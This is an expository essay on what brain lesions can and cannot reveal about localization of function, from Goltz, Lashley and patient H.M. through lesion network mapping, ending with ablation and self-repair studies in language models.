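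Ferrier's position was compatible even with a dog that walked and avoided furniture without a cortex. If the lower parts of a dog's brain can manage walking and simple seeing, such a dog doesn't show what its cortex normally adds. Ferrier argued that the right question was whether the animal had lost some higher form of the ability. He pointed out that Goltz's own dogs could hardly use their paws as hands once both motor areas had been destroyed.

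The two sides also had different rules of evidence. Gamboa shows in *Goltz against cerebral localization* that Goltz accepted a loss as evidence for a centre only if it was permanent and occurred in every case, because a temporary loss might come from the operation's side effects on other parts of the brain. Hitzig and Munk refused to discard temporary losses. Goltz withdrew one of his own claims under his rule. In 1876 he had reported that dogs with damage to both hemispheres permanently lost the ability to hold things with their front paws, but in 1879 he watched new dogs for longer and saw some of them recover.

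Goltz gave much more weight to abilities that survived. If an animal can still see after an operation, the tissue it lost cannot be the only tissue that supports sight. That reasoning is sound, but the missing tissue may still have contributed to sight or been necessary for some kinds of seeing.

One of Goltz's best experiments has this ambiguity. He removed both of a dog's occipital lobes, at the back of the brain, where Munk had placed vision, and laid sheets of white paper on the floor. Healthy dogs trampled over the paper, but this dog walked round it as if it were an obstacle, and when blindfolded it resisted moving. Goltz concluded that the dog saw well but could not recognise what it saw. Munk already called this condition mind-blindness. The two men could describe the dog in almost the same words and still disagree about whether it had lost its vision.

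Goltz and Hitzig also worked at different scales. Goltz thought it best to establish what large regions do before studying small ones, so he removed whole quarters of the hemispheres. Hitzig said that logic simply required anyone testing for small centres to make small wounds. Goltz replied that his water jet never removed the same tissue twice, so if the brain consisted of separate centres, different dogs should have lost different abilities. Yet in one series of 51 dogs, the symptoms were much alike.

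Goltz's results count more against a few large centres, each indispensable, than against a patchwork of small ones. A very large wound damages part of many small centres at once and may not remove any of them completely, so we would expect similar symptoms if the brain had small centres too.

By 1884 Goltz accepted that different areas of the hemispheres are not equivalent and denied only that functions have tightly bounded centres. Several localizers held similar views. Sigmund Exner distinguished areas where damage always produced a symptom from areas where it often did. In his survey of patients, arm weakness followed damage almost anywhere on the outer surface of the hemisphere, though most of the cases clustered in one region. Luigi Luciani proposed large, overlapping centres, but Goltz dismissed this theory because he could not think of a result that would refute it.

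Recovery was also hard for Ferrier's side to explain. Charles Sherrington examined Goltz's dogs and found that they could run, leap and turn after the main pathway from motor cortex to spinal cord had degenerated on both sides. *Progress in Neurology* (1902) describes experiments in which Sherrington and Albert Grünbaum removed the arm or leg area of the motor cortex in apes, and the resulting paralysis disappeared in about five weeks. In later work, Sherrington and his colleagues searched for the part that had taken over. They stimulated the tissue around the wound and the motor area on the other side, but neither moved the recovered limb. Removing those areas as well caused no new loss in the limb.

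Part of the answer came from describing the movements in more detail. In 1968 Donald Lawrence and Henricus Kuypers cut the same pathway on both sides in monkeys and had them pick food out of small holes. As Lopes and colleagues recount, the monkeys kept most of their movements but could no longer move their fingers independently, so they used a coarser grasp instead of pinching the food between two fingers.

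### Lashley's rats

The American psychologist Karl Lashley made the most systematic case for a distributed function in *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929). He asked whether the place or the amount of brain damage determines how well a rat learns and remembers a maze. He studied learning by damaging the cortex before training, and memory by damaging it after training and then retesting the rat. The mazes varied in difficulty, and the hardest had eight blind alleys. The wounds were in many different positions and covered anywhere from a small percentage of the cortex to well over half. After each rat died, he mapped its wound and calculated the share of the cortex it had lost.

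The number of errors rose with the share destroyed, most steeply in the hard maze, and the position of the wound made little difference. Lashley described this with two terms. Equipotentiality is the capacity of any intact part of an area to carry out the function that would disappear if the whole area were gone, perhaps less efficiently. Mass action means that efficiency falls in proportion to the amount of the area destroyed, whichever part of it that is. With p for the percentage destroyed, the simplest version is

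errors = a + b·p

where a is the score of an undamaged rat, b is larger for harder mazes, and nothing in the formula refers to place.

Lashley limited both ideas to certain parts of the brain and certain tasks. He thought equipotentiality probably held only for functions more complex than simple sensation or movement. When he trained rats to choose the brighter of two alleys, damage to the back of the cortex abolished the habit and damage elsewhere did not. But rats that lost the same region before training learned the habit at about the normal rate, so the region was necessary for remembering the habit but not for learning it.

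Walter Hunter and other critics replied that running a maze uses several abilities at once. A rat can find its way by sight, touch, smell, the feel of its own movements and its memory of earlier turns. Suppose that each of these five abilities depends on its own fifth of the cortex, and that every 1% of cortex destroyed adds one error. Destroying 10% of the cortex then adds ten errors wherever the damage is, and destroying 30% adds thirty. The scores show mass action even though every ability has a strict location. A maze score adds the separate losses together, so it can't by itself distinguish strict localization from Lashley's theory.

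Lashley had a good answer to Hunter about sight. Blinding rats harmed their maze running much less than removing their visual cortex did. Rats that had learned the maze while blind also lost the habit when he removed their visual cortex, so this region does something for maze running besides seeing. That rules out the simplest form of Hunter's explanation, but the result would be the same whether the region had two specific functions or shared in a general one.

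### Patient H.M.

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville operated on Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old with severe epilepsy, known until his death as H.M. Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, a curved structure beneath the outer cortex. The seizures became less severe, but Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of what happened to him.

The psychologist Brenda Milner tested him two years later. His IQ was 112, slightly higher than before the operation, but he scored 67 on a memory scale with an average of 100. He could hold a conversation and repeat a short list of digits, but he forgot both once his attention moved elsewhere. Scoville and Milner compared him with other patients and found no such impairment in those who had lost only the tissue in front of the hippocampus. The impairment was worse in patients who had lost more of the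 hippocampus.

Milner later asked him to trace the outline of a star while watching his hand in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each time he did not remember having done it before. He could still learn a skill and recall much of his early life, but he could no longer form new memories that he could consciously recall, so "memory" was too broad a name for what he had lost.

Lashley cut mainly into the outer cortex and measured a habit that many cues could support, so H.M.'s case doesn't contradict his results. But it does refute the broader idea that every kind of memory depends only on how much of the brain remains.

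As with Broca's patients, later scans corrected the anatomy. Scoville had estimated that he removed tissue to a depth of eight centimetres, but MRI in the 1990s showed about five, with some of the hippocampus still in place and neighbouring structures gone. The case shows that a local removal can cause a specific loss, but it doesn't by itself show that damage to the hippocampus alone caused that loss.

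### Many functions for one region

Neuroscientists now accept parts of both positions. Genon and colleagues describe a principle of segregation, by which the cortex consists of regions with different structures and specialities, and a principle of integration, by which each mental ability depends on exchanges between regions, so no region is sufficient by itself. They also accept that different brain systems can produce the same behaviour, so many behaviours may have no single area that is both necessary and sufficient.

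Surgery on awake patients provides good evidence for specialization in the brain. Surgeons briefly disable a spot of about five square millimetres with a small current and watch whether the patient's performance changes. Alexandratou and colleagues combined 21 studies covering 954 patients and 4,325 spots where stimulation had an effect. The spots that affected movement centred on the precentral gyrus in both hemispheres, the strip that Ferrier had largely destroyed in his monkey, but also spread into the surrounding regions. Surgeons test only where they need to operate and only with a few tasks, so these studies provide little evidence about what else those spots do.

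Researchers have linked the hippocampus to several kinds of memory, and also to navigation, imagining scenes, detecting novelty and creative thinking. Genon and colleagues suspect that many of these labels describe different aspects of one contribution. They distinguish a behavioural function, psychology's name for something a person does, from an operation-function, the computation that a region contributes to it. In their view, most studies have looked for the region behind a given behaviour, instead of choosing a region and asking what it does across many behaviours. A region's core operation is still a hypothesis, because nobody observes it directly.

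Even the motor cortex still has no agreed function in some species. Lopes and colleagues trained rats to cross a row of obstacles and found that animals without a motor cortex did as well as intact ones on many measures, much as Goltz would have expected. But when the experimenters made the obstacles collapse unexpectedly under the rats' feet, the animals without a motor cortex coped clearly worse.

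## What damage to a part can and cannot show

In 1874 the neurologist John Hughlings Jackson warned that locating the damage that destroys speech is not the same as locating speech. Broca had inferred the second from the first, but Jackson's patients gave him reason to doubt that inference. According to *Affective Prosody and Its Impact on the Neurology of Language*, he noticed that people with severe aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, still gestured a great deal and often cursed. He suspected that the right hemisphere produced this emotional speech. According to *Jackson's Parrot*, Broca's own patient could utter a few oaths besides the syllable that gave him his nickname. The damage had destroyed something narrower than speech, and its location did not show what that was.

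The psychologist Richard Gregory made a similar argument about machines in a 1961 essay. Removing a resistor from a radio may make the radio howl. The howl is what the remaining parts do without the resistor, so it doesn't show that the resistor's function was to suppress howling. To explain the howl, an engineer has to know how the circuit works. Gregory argued that removing part of a brain likewise shows how the rest behaves without that part, which is only indirect evidence of what the part did.

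People who study brain damage often want to draw a more modest conclusion, that a task depends on a certain part. Gregory's argument allows for this, but the conclusion can still be wrong, partly because damage to one part of the brain also affects others.

### Effects at a distance

In 1914 the neurologist Constantin von Monakow used the term diaschisis for a loss of function in an undamaged brain region that no longer receives its usual input from a damaged one. The undamaged region may recover within days or weeks, and the patient may improve with it. A doctor who examines the patient before then can mistakenly attribute to the damaged region abilities that belong to the undamaged one.

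Bell and Bultitude (2018), in *Methods matter*, describe an experiment by Otchy and colleagues that showed this happening in songbirds. A zebra finch's song depends on a brain area called HVC, which receives signals from another area called Nif. Earlier results on Nif seemed to conflict, because birds could sing after permanently losing it but sang badly when experimenters briefly silenced it. Otchy and colleagues silenced Nif while recording from HVC. The birds sang much as they would without an HVC, and HVC's activity was abnormal. The experimenters then destroyed Nif and kept recording. The song and HVC's activity were both disturbed at first, but recovered within a day or two.

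So the finches didn't need Nif's signals to produce their song. The sudden loss of Nif had disrupted HVC, which then adjusted. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* (2025), experimenters used 200-millisecond flashes of light to disturb the endings of Nif's fibres in HVC while four birds sang, and found no measurable change in the accuracy of the song.

Researchers now call an area like Nif permissive, meaning that other areas need its activity to work normally but do not get essential information from it. An instructive area supplies information that the task uses. Silencing either kind can abolish a behaviour, and animals can recover from the loss of either, so a single experiment often can't distinguish them. In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish them with three experiments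 in sequence on the primary visual cortex of mice.

The mice had to detect faint visual patterns. When the experimenters silenced the visual cortex on one trial in three, the mice did much worse on those trials. The experimenters then kept it silent throughout every session for six days, and by the first full day the mice had largely recovered. When the experimenters went back to silencing it on only one trial in three, the impairment returned.

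If the mice had recovered because another area had adjusted to losing its input, as HVC did, they should have coped better in the last stage. Quintana and colleagues conclude that mice normally use the visual cortex for this task and can switch to other circuits when it is unavailable for long enough. Their silencing reduced the cortex's firing by about 76%, so the remaining activity may have helped the mice recover. But mice with a destroyed visual cortex also recovered much, but not all, of their ability. Those mice had lost many neurons in the visual part of the thalamus too, so the missing cortex may not be the only cause of their lasting impairment.

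### When either part is enough

Damage can also have too little effect, because another part does the same job. Monkeys have two routes for starting a saccade, the quick jump of the eyes from one point to another. One runs through the frontal eye field in the cortex and the other through the superior colliculus in the midbrain, and both connect directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes. As Bell and Bultitude recount, monkeys that permanently lose only one of these structures have trouble with saccades for a while, but those that lose both never fully recover.

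Someone who tested each structure separately, and only after the animals had recovered, would have concluded that neither mattered. But the two routes aren't fully independent. When experimenters briefly numbed the colliculus and stimulated the frontal eye field, they often couldn't produce a saccade, and the saccades they did produce varied unusually in where they landed. The frontal route seems to need time to reorganise before it can work alone.

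The simplest case of redundancy has two parts, A and B, either of which is enough. Write v for performance when only the listed parts are intact:

v(neither) = 0, v(A) = 1, v(B) = 1, v(A and B) = 1

Removing A alone from the intact system changes performance by v(A and B) − v(B) = 0, and removing B alone also changes it by 0. Measured by single lesions, neither part therefore contributes anything, even though the system's performance of 1 depends entirely on the two of them.

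The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, deals with this by averaging what each part adds to performance over every order of adding the parts to an empty system. If A comes first, it raises performance from 0 to 1 and B then adds nothing; if B comes first, the reverse happens. So A and B each have a Shapley value of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, and the values add up to the whole performance.

For the hundred components described earlier, where the behaviour occurs only if more than fifty are intact, the fifty-first component added always switches the behaviour on. Each component has a 1 in 100 chance of being fifty-first, so each gets a share of 0.01, whereas deleting them one at a time gave each zero.

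The shares alone don't show how the parts work together. Suppose that A and B are both needed, so performance is 1 with both intact and 0 otherwise. Whichever part is added second now adds 1, so each again gets ½. Anyone removing a part would want to know which case applied, because removing either one is safe in the earlier case but not in this one. The performance scores for the separate combinations distinguish the two cases, but averaging them into Shapley values hides the difference.

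Those scores are also hard to get, because a system of n parts has 2ⁿ combinations of intact and missing parts. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, applied the method to 148 people who had just had a stroke. They divided each hemisphere into eight regions, which gives 256 combinations for each, but had only 77 patterns of damage for the left hemisphere and 72 for the right. They trained a statistical model on these patients and used its predictions for all 256 combinations. The shares they calculated therefore depend on how well the model predicts the effects of injuries that none of the patients had.

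### Double dissociation

Clinicians often can't test combinations of damage and have to compare patients with different injuries. Suppose one patient can name tools but not animals. This is a single dissociation, and it may mean only that animals are harder to name, so that any brain damage impairs naming them first. If a second patient with damage elsewhere can name animals but not tools, a difference in difficulty can't explain both cases. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and have traditionally taken it as good evidence that two abilities depend on separate parts of the brain.

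In 1994 the psychologist Martha Farah criticised the locality assumption behind this reasoning, which holds that damage to one component leaves the others working as they did before, so that the patient's behaviour shows a normal mind minus one part. Farah argued that this is unlikely in a brain whose parts constantly influence each other. One of her examples was a small artificial neural network she had built with James McClelland. Some of its units stored what things look like and others stored what they do or are for. Damage to the visual units mainly impaired its knowledge of living things, and damage to the functional units mainly that of nonliving things, although no unit was reserved for either category.

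A made-up calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose naming animals relies 80% on visual knowledge and 20% on functional knowledge, while naming tools relies 40% on visual and 60% on functional. Suppose also that a patient needs 75% of the normal total to pass a test.

| Damage | Left for animals | Left for tools |
|---|---|---|
| Half of visual knowledge lost | 60% (fails) | 80% (passes) |
| Half of functional knowledge lost | 90% (passes) | 70% (fails) |

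The patients show a perfect double dissociation between animals and tools. There are two separate stores, so the clinician would be right to infer that the brain has separate parts but wrong about what they contain. Farah and McClelland's network also violated the locality assumption. Damage to its visual units impaired its retrieval of functional facts about living things, even though the functional units were intact, because retrieving those facts partly depended on visual activity.

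According to Zavaglia and colleagues, Young and colleagues argued in 2000 that even a double dissociation can mislead when regions interact. One reason is that a second injury sometimes undoes the effect of the first. In *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping*, Xu, Jha and Nachev (2018) give an example from people with neglect, who ignore one side of space after damage to the parietal lobe. Later damage to the frontal eye field on the other side of the brain can completely reverse the condition. Studying only the second injury would not reveal this, because its effect depends on the first. Triple dissociations have the same weakness. On a strict view, researchers can be sure what each region contributes only after testing every combination of intact and damaged regions.

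No study of patients could meet that standard. It is also stricter than many questions require, because such reversals show that double dissociations can mislead but not how often they do. A double dissociation is still strong evidence against the idea that both tasks rely only on one general resource.

### Damage that comes in patterns

The arguments so far assume that the experimenter knows which part is missing, which is not always true. After H.M.'s operation, Mortimer Mishkin tested monkeys on recognising objects they had seen before. Monkeys that lost either the hippocampus or the amygdala, a neighbouring structure, were only mildly impaired, while those that lost both did badly. The two structures seemed able to stand in for each other, as in the case of eye movements. But Mishkin had removed the tissue by suction, and to reach both structures he had to damage the cortex beside them.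 Later experimenters damaged only that cortex and found a similar impairment. When others killed the cells of the hippocampus and amygdala with a toxin that spared the cortex and passing nerve fibres, the monkeys did the task normally.

Strokes cause the same difficulty on a larger scale, because they follow the blood vessels. If one artery supplies two areas, a blockage tends to damage both. Suppose a function needs all five parts of area A, so that losing any one part destroys the function. Ten patients have lost the function, two through damage to each part. All ten also have damage to area B, which shares an artery with A but has nothing to do with the function. Ten other patients have damage elsewhere and no impairment. A researcher who checks the brain point by point will find that each part of A is damaged in only two of the ten impaired patients, while B is damaged in all ten, and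 will wrongly conclude that the function depends on B.

Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, measured how large this error is for real strokes. They used brain scans from 581 stroke patients but simulated the symptoms, because nobody knows for certain where the functions behind real symptoms are. They chose one small cube of the brain (a voxel), pretended that a function depended on it alone, and counted every patient whose stroke had reached it as impaired. They then ran the standard point-by-point analysis and measured the distance from the true voxel to the centre of the region the analysis identified. They repeated this for 90,469 voxels.

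The average error was 15.7 millimetres, enough to put a function in the wrong lobe. The errors consistently ran in directions that roughly followed the arteries. Many locations in the cortex, for example, shifted into the white matter beneath it. A larger study would therefore produce the same errors with greater statistical confidence, and a second study would repeat them. When Mah and colleagues used whole areas of cortex instead of single voxels, and assumed that damage to a fifth of an area would cause the symptom 90% of the time, the average error was 15.9 millimetres.

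They also tried a function that fails when either of two areas is damaged. They chose two areas that researchers had linked to neglect, one in the frontal lobe and one in the parietal lobe. The standard analysis placed the function mostly outside both, in the temporal lobe, where an earlier study of real patients had placed neglect. A classifier that considered the whole pattern of damage at once identified both areas. Mah and colleagues warn that such methods need hundreds or thousands of patients and may not work for functions with more than two sites.

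Xu and colleagues argue that the shape of the damage is a bigger problem than the complexity of the brain. They imagine a disease that destroys single voxels at random. A researcher studying it could eventually find every area that a function depends on, although finding several would take more patients. With real strokes, the point-by-point method goes wrong even when the function depends on just one voxel. Many studies correct for the total size of each stroke, but this doesn't help. Nachev (2014) points out in *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis* that strokes reaching the cortex tend to be larger, so the correction biases the results against the cortex.

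If two brain areas are always damaged together, no statistical method can separate their effects, as Moore, Demeyere and colleagues (2023) note in *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research*. Experimenters who can choose exactly what to remove, including engineers who delete components of a language model, don't have this particular problem.

### Every transistor in a processor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried lesions on a system that people already understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers, that was detailed enough to run the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each game would still start.

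Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the three games, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. A neuroscientist who didn't know how processors work might have concluded that some of those transistors were specifically for Donkey Kong.

Jonas and Kording knew that no transistor is specific to one game. The transistors make up simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. A transistor can look specific to a game if, for example, that game is the only one of the three tested that uses a certain instruction while starting up. A fourth game could easily turn out to need the same transistor. The damage was clean and the results were correct, but the experimenters had described them in terms of games, and the processor has no parts that correspond to games. Gall's proposed brain organs for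 love of offspring and the instinct to kill had the same problem.

Jonas and Kording think lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation, such as one kind of addition. Neuroscientists face the same difficulty, because almost any task an animal can perform uses many operations at once. Hunter made the same complaint about Lashley's mazes.

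The comparison between a processor and a brain is limited because a processor's transistors are all of one type and it can't reorganise itself after damage. Jonas and Kording also grant that removing larger pieces, such as a whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions, though they wouldn't call the result understanding. Their experiment is therefore a fair test of whether lesions reveal how a system computes, but we can learn little from it about how specialised the parts of a brain are.

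### Lesion network mapping

Patients with the same symptom often have damage in different parts of the brain. In 2015 researchers introduced lesion network mapping to look for a network that connects those parts. Researchers have since used it in more than 200 papers and at least seven clinical trials, some of which use the maps to decide where to stimulate patients' brains.

In this method, the researcher first marks each patient's damage on a standard brain. The researcher then calculates how closely activity at the damaged location rises and falls with activity everywhere else, using scans of about 1,000 healthy people at rest instead of the patients' own brain activity. This produces one connectivity map per patient. Finally, the researcher averages the maps, or keeps the regions that appear in most of them, and calls the result the symptom's network.

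Van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, showed that these steps reduce to a short formula. Let C be a table of the average connectivity between every pair of regions in the healthy people, and let M be a table with one row per patient that marks the damaged regions. Then

map = Σ (M × C)

where the sum runs over patients. Multiplying by M just picks out the rows of C for the damaged regions, and the sum adds them up. Every study uses practically the same C. If the patients' damage is spread widely over the brain, the method adds up nearly all the rows, and the map shows which regions have the strongest connections in general, whatever the symptom.

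A brain with five regions is enough to show this. Region H is a hub with strong connections to the other four. The table leaves out each region's connection with itself.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Region 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Region 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Region 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Region H | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 |
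| **Disorder X (rows 1 + 2)** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| **Disorder Y (rows 3 + 4)** | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Two patients have disorder X, one with damage in region 1 and the other in region 2. Two others have disorder Y, with damage in regions 3 and 4. The disorders share no damaged region, yet their maps have a correlation of 0.94, and both maps point to H, which is intact in all four patients.

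Van den Heuvel and colleagues found the same thing when they re-analysed 102 published maps from 72 studies. The map for post-traumatic stress disorder correlated at 0.73 with one for cognitive decline in people receiving brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. Parts of the insula, the anterior cingulate and the frontal cortex appeared in up to 74% of the maps. When the team moved the damage to random places, the new maps correlated at 0.73 to 0.95 with the originals in the examples they report. With 20 to 25 scattered lesions, a typical number for such studies, a map's correlation with the row sums of C was already above 0.62. Nine general properties of C accounted for an average of 93% of the variation in the maps with usable lesion data.

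The critique is weaker for studies of patients whose damage is concentrated in one place. About half of the lesions behind a published amnesia map were in the thalamus, and that map had a correlation of only 0.12 with the row sums. Van den Heuvel and colleagues stress that it still matched the sum of the rows for the damaged regions almost perfectly. But the formula guarantees such a match for any set of lesions, so it doesn't show that the map is unspecific. The team found that a variant of the method, which weights each patient's map by the severity of the symptom, also produces maps that mostly reflect the main patterns in C.

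Replies began within weeks. Askham (2026), in *'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, reports that Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox of Harvard, two leading users of the method, posted a new analysis of their data in February. They argued that their maps do differ between conditions, and that their studies already test for this by comparing each map with maps of lesions that cause other symptoms. Siddiqi said the critics had left this test out. The critics do discuss it in their paper, and argue that it largely repeats an earlier step. In their simulations, sets of made-up lesions with modest overlap usually passed the whole series of tests.

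Even given that result, overlap between real patients' lesions can be evidence about the symptom. If a symptom depends on one place in the brain, the lesions that cause it should cluster there. But lesions may also cluster because of the arteries, so the comparison group needs to have had strokes of the same kind.

The five-region example shows what the defenders hope to recover. Two lesions placed at random among regions 1 to 4 give an average map of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.5. Subtracting this from the map for X leaves −0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. Subtracting it from the map for Y leaves the same numbers with opposite signs. This removes the hub, which had made the two maps look almost identical. The original maps already contained the information about the lesions, but it was small, and in real data it has to stand out from noise.

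Van den Heuvel and colleagues doubt that lesion network mapping works. In one test, 70 of the 78 maps with usable lesion data did not differ significantly from maps of random lesions. Luca Cocchi, a member of the team, told The Transmitter that the method is probably not salvageable (*Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*).

In May, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) came to a more hopeful conclusion in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*. They moved each lesion to random places 10,000 times, preserving its size and shape and the overall amount of overlap, and kept only the regions where the real map exceeded the random ones. For 40 people with visual problems, mainly the visual cortex and the part of the thalamus that supplies it remained, which is the correct result. The maps for amnesia and stuttering also survived, and the hippocampus was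 prominent in the amnesia map. Nothing remained of the published migraine map, or of the maps from 100 artificial lesions and from 100 lesions drawn from a mixture of disorders.

The two sets of results are compatible, since a few conditions can have a recognisable network even though most published maps do not show one. It is reasonable to distrust any map that has not passed a test against random lesions, because the migraine map looked convincing and failed. Even a map that passes shows only what the damaged locations are connected to in healthy people. To learn whether the network matters for the symptom, researchers have to predict symptoms in new patients or change them by stimulation. A 2020 study tried to predict impairments after stroke from such maps and failed. Fox regards helping patients as the most important test, and the clinical trials will provide some evidence on whether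 the maps do that.

### Evidence of necessity

Several of the sharpest critics of brain-damage studies still defend them. Mah and colleagues hold that researchers can show a function needs a brain region only by disrupting the region and finding that the function fails. Moore and colleagues prefer lesion studies to brain scans for the same reason, since scans show that a region is involved in a task but not that the task needs it.

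A claim that a part is necessary has to state the conditions under which it is necessary. A zebra finch needs Nif in the first hours after losing it, but not two days later. A monkey that has adapted to losing its superior colliculus needs its frontal eye field, but a monkey that has both structures can adapt to losing either one.

Well-designed damage can also test whether two areas work together. Bell and Bultitude describe a technique in which experimenters remove area A from one hemisphere and area B from the other. The animal can usually still do the task, because it has one of each area left and the hemispheres can exchange signals. The experimenters then cut the connections between the hemispheres. If the animal now fails, the task requires A and B to communicate. Recordings could show that the two areas are active at the same time, but not that the animal fails when they can't communicate.

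## Searching for mechanisms in the weights of language models

Anyone with a language model's weights can delete exactly one part and then restore it, which nobody can do with a brain. But redundancy, interactions between parts and badly chosen names for functions cause as many problems as they did for neurologists. Researchers have therefore also tried copying weights from one model into another, and splitting the weights into pieces that don't have to match any attention head or layer.

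### Knocking out parts of a model

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five models of about a billion parameters each and looked for symptoms of aphasia in their output. Each layer of these models has seven main weight matrices, four for attention and three in the MLP. The researchers set roughly a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the weights to zero in one matrix at a time. They then used another language model to check the 112,426 answers for symptoms such as missing function words, invented words and empty speech.

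After damage to an MLP matrix, 59.4% of answers had at least one symptom, compared with 56.8% after damage to an attention matrix. The mix of symptoms also differed slightly but reliably between the two. Depth had a clearer effect. Problems with grammar and meaning mostly followed damage to early layers, and damage to the last 30% or so of the layers did almost nothing. So the type and depth of a component affect how the model fails, but these results give no evidence that grammar is located in a single matrix.

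The models' failures did not look much like those of patients. The same scorer found word-finding trouble in 22.2% of 6,000 speech samples from people with and without aphasia, but in 0.3% of the models' answers. The models got stuck in repetition loops four times as often as the people did.

Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, found more resemblance. They disrupted layers of a 13-billion-parameter model that can also process images and had it name pictures and complete sentences. A statistical model trained on stroke patients then predicted, from the errors alone, where a patient who made them would have brain damage. In about two thirds of the test conditions, the prediction matched better than chance the real damage of the five patients with the most similar errors. But the link between errors and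 brain regions comes entirely from the patients. The result shows that a disrupted model often makes a humanlike mix of errors, and Fridriksson and colleagues don't claim that its layers divide up the work as brain regions do.

### A search for damage that produces a chosen symptom

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), from October, started with the symptom and searched for the damage. The researchers first trained a classifier on transcripts of people retelling Cinderella or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The classifier distinguishes healthy speech from several types of aphasia, including Broca's (halting and ungrammatical) and Wernicke's (fluent but hard to make sense of). It also has a class for "model scrambles", failures no patient would produce, such as strings of stray brackets.

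The search first deletes each attention head individually and ranks the heads by how strongly the model's answer then resembles the chosen type. Next, it deletes heads in that order, keeping the earlier ones deleted, until the classifier gives the type a probability above 50%. Then it puts heads back one at a time (or in batches, if there are many) as long as the probability stays above 50%.

The researchers tried this in 66 settings, combining 11 models, two stories and three targets (any aphasia, Broca's or Wernicke's). It succeeded in 54 settings and produced scrambled text in the other 12. They could induce some form of aphasia in every model, Broca's type in 15 of 22 settings and Wernicke's in 17 of 22. With 101 attention heads removed, Llama-2-13B told Cinderella in fragments such as "to tell a tale of Ct..", though it still answered yes when asked whether it knew the story.

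The heads in such a set act together. The researchers restored one head at a time while the model read the prompt, and in a typical set this removed the symptom for 83% of the heads. That is partly a result of the search, which had already restored every head it could without losing the symptom. The answers are better evidence that the heads act together. Of those that lost the symptom, 80% were scrambles and only 13% were like healthy speech. If each head supplied its own share of normal speech, restoring one should have moved the answer slightly towards normal.

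Calling such a set of heads the model's Broca's area would be a mistake. The sets for Broca's and Wernicke's types shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller set, and across all pairs they shared three times as many heads as expected by chance. On other prompts, the damaged models still wrote badly, but only 1 of 184 answers showed the targeted type. The search had tried many combinations of heads and kept one that made a single answer look a particular way, so it had probably fitted that answer rather than a general language function.

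An intervention on activations generalized better to new prompts. The researchers had each model read the patients' transcripts and the healthy ones, took the difference between the average activations, and added that direction at one layer while the undamaged model wrote. The classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts, compared with 1 of 139 when the researchers deleted heads from the same models. By this measure, the symptom is easier to localize to an activation site than to a set of heads. However, the direction may work because the model has learned to imitate aphasic speech. In that case, it tells us little about how the model normally produces grammatical text.

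### What a zero does to a model

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) describes a possible flaw in all of these experiments. A part's activations are rarely zero in normal use, so setting them to zero gives later layers an input unlike any they received in training. The model may fail for that reason alone, so a drop in performance doesn't show whether the deleted part mattered for the task.

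Suppose a head adds nearly the same vector to the residual stream on every input, and later layers have adapted to its presence. The head carries no information about the question, but removing it shifts every later computation. Replacing its output with the average output would leave the model almost unchanged. (This is the machine version of a permissive brain area such as Nif in the zebra finch.)

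Replacing activations with their average is safer than replacing them with zeros, but the average can still be unusual. A head that is always either strongly active or silent never produces its own average. Hanna and colleagues prefer patching, which replaces activations with those from a similar prompt that calls for a different answer. For example, a model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and "The key on the cabinet" with "is". Swapping one part's activations between these prompts tests whether that part carries the information about grammatical number, using only values that the model really produces.

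Roll and colleagues checked their results by replacing weights with their average instead of zero, and found similar symptoms. This makes it less likely that the zeros caused the pattern, but the model wasn't trained with an average weight matrix either.

Hanna and colleagues also point out that an ablation can show that a part is necessary for a task, but not that it is sufficient. They therefore look for circuits, the smallest sets of connections that still perform a task when activations from the contrasting prompt replace everything else. Across five models and ten tasks, circuits for different grammatical tasks overlapped little. Yet a circuit for one grammatical task usually performed other grammatical tasks better than it performed reasoning or factual knowledge tasks. Two circuits can thus share few connections and still have related functions, so low overlap is weak evidence of separate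 mechanisms.

### Self-repair

A deletion can also have too small an effect, because other parts of the model compensate for it. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind removed attention layers from a language model and found that a later layer changed its output and made up for part of the loss. Work published in 2024 found the same self-repair in several families of models when researchers deleted single attention heads. The repair was usually incomplete, varied widely between prompts and sometimes overcompensated.

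Researchers measure this repair by comparing what a part contributes directly with what the model loses without it. If an attention head adds 2 points to the score of the correct answer, but deleting it lowers that score by only 0.6, the other parts have made up for 1.4 points, or 70%. Measuring only the drop would capture less than a third of the head's direct contribution.

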